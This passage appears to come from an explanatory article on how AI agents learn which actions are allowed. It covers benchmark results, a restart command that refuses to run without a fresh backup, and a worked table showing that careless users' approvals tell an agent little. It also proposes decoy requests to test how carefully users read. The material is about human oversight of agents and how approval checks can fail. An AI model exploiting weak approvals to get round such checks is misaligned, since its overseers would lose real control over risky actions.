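The agents were very good at judging an action but much worse at gathering the evidence for it. Once they had the facts they needed, they usually carried out a single action correctly. Scores also depended on the software used to run the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 63.0% overall with one set of tools and 57.5% with another. Companies have since released stronger models, so these scores may understate what the best agents can now do.

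This suggests that the company shouldn't rely on the server agent to remember to check for a backup. The restart command itself could check for a fresh backup and stop if there isn't one. This would forbid only restarts without a fresh backup, so the agent could still use its judgment about everything else.

### What approvals can teach

Some agents ask for permission before taking a risky step, and each request leaves a record of the situation, the proposed action and the user's answer. A refusal is much better evidence of a prohibition than an action's absence from ordinary logs, because the user was at least shown the option. An action may be absent from ordinary logs only because nobody considered it.

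An approval is weaker evidence than it looks, since people may click "yes" without reading. Suppose 10% of an agent's requests are unacceptable, and a careful user and a careless user each approve 98% of the acceptable ones. The careful user approves 20% of the unacceptable requests, while the careless user approves 90%.

| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all requests approved | 90% | 97% |
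| Chance that an approved request was unacceptable | 2% | 9% |
| Chance that a refused request was unacceptable | 82% | 36% |

Both users approve at least nine requests in ten, but the agent learns almost nothing from the careless user's approvals. Before reading the answer, one would expect 10% of the requests to be unacceptable. The company could measure how carefully people read by occasionally including a harmless test request that they ought to refuse, such as deleting a nonexistent file with an alarming name. This would adapt the idea of positive controls, and would work only if users didn't learn to recognise the tests.

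Approvals can also mislead a learner when the user knows something the agent doesn't. An engineer who has just made a backup may approve a forced restart, and the agent may conclude that forced restarts are fine. The request should state the conditions that matter, such as "no fresh backup found", and let the user give a short reason for the answer. If the agent then records what happened after each approved restart, the company will have data on outcomes as well as users' judgments, though not for the restarts that users refused.
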